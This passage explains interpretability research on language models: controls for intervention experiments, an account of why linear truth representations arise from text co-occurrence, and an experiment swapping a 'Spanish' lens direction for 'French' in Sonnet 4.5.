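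Some intervention effects are harder to produce by accident than others. Almost any direction that favours the word "true" can switch a true-or-false answer, but an edit to the model's representation of an Othello disc has to produce a particular set of legal moves. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends further controls, including paraphrases that preserve the fact, matched statements with reversed labels, and random directions of the same size.

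*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible reason why a model would use a truth representation. If true statements tend to appear near true ones, and false statements near false ones, a model can better predict what comes next by tracking which kind of text it is processing. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. The paper reports a similar pattern in pretrained language models. This is a plausible everyday use for a truth representation, but it concerns the reliability of the surrounding text more than what the model itself takes to be true.

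A model may also use a representation in some tasks but not in others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks. The model clearly used the passage's language when continuing it, but it didn't use the representation that the lens had found.
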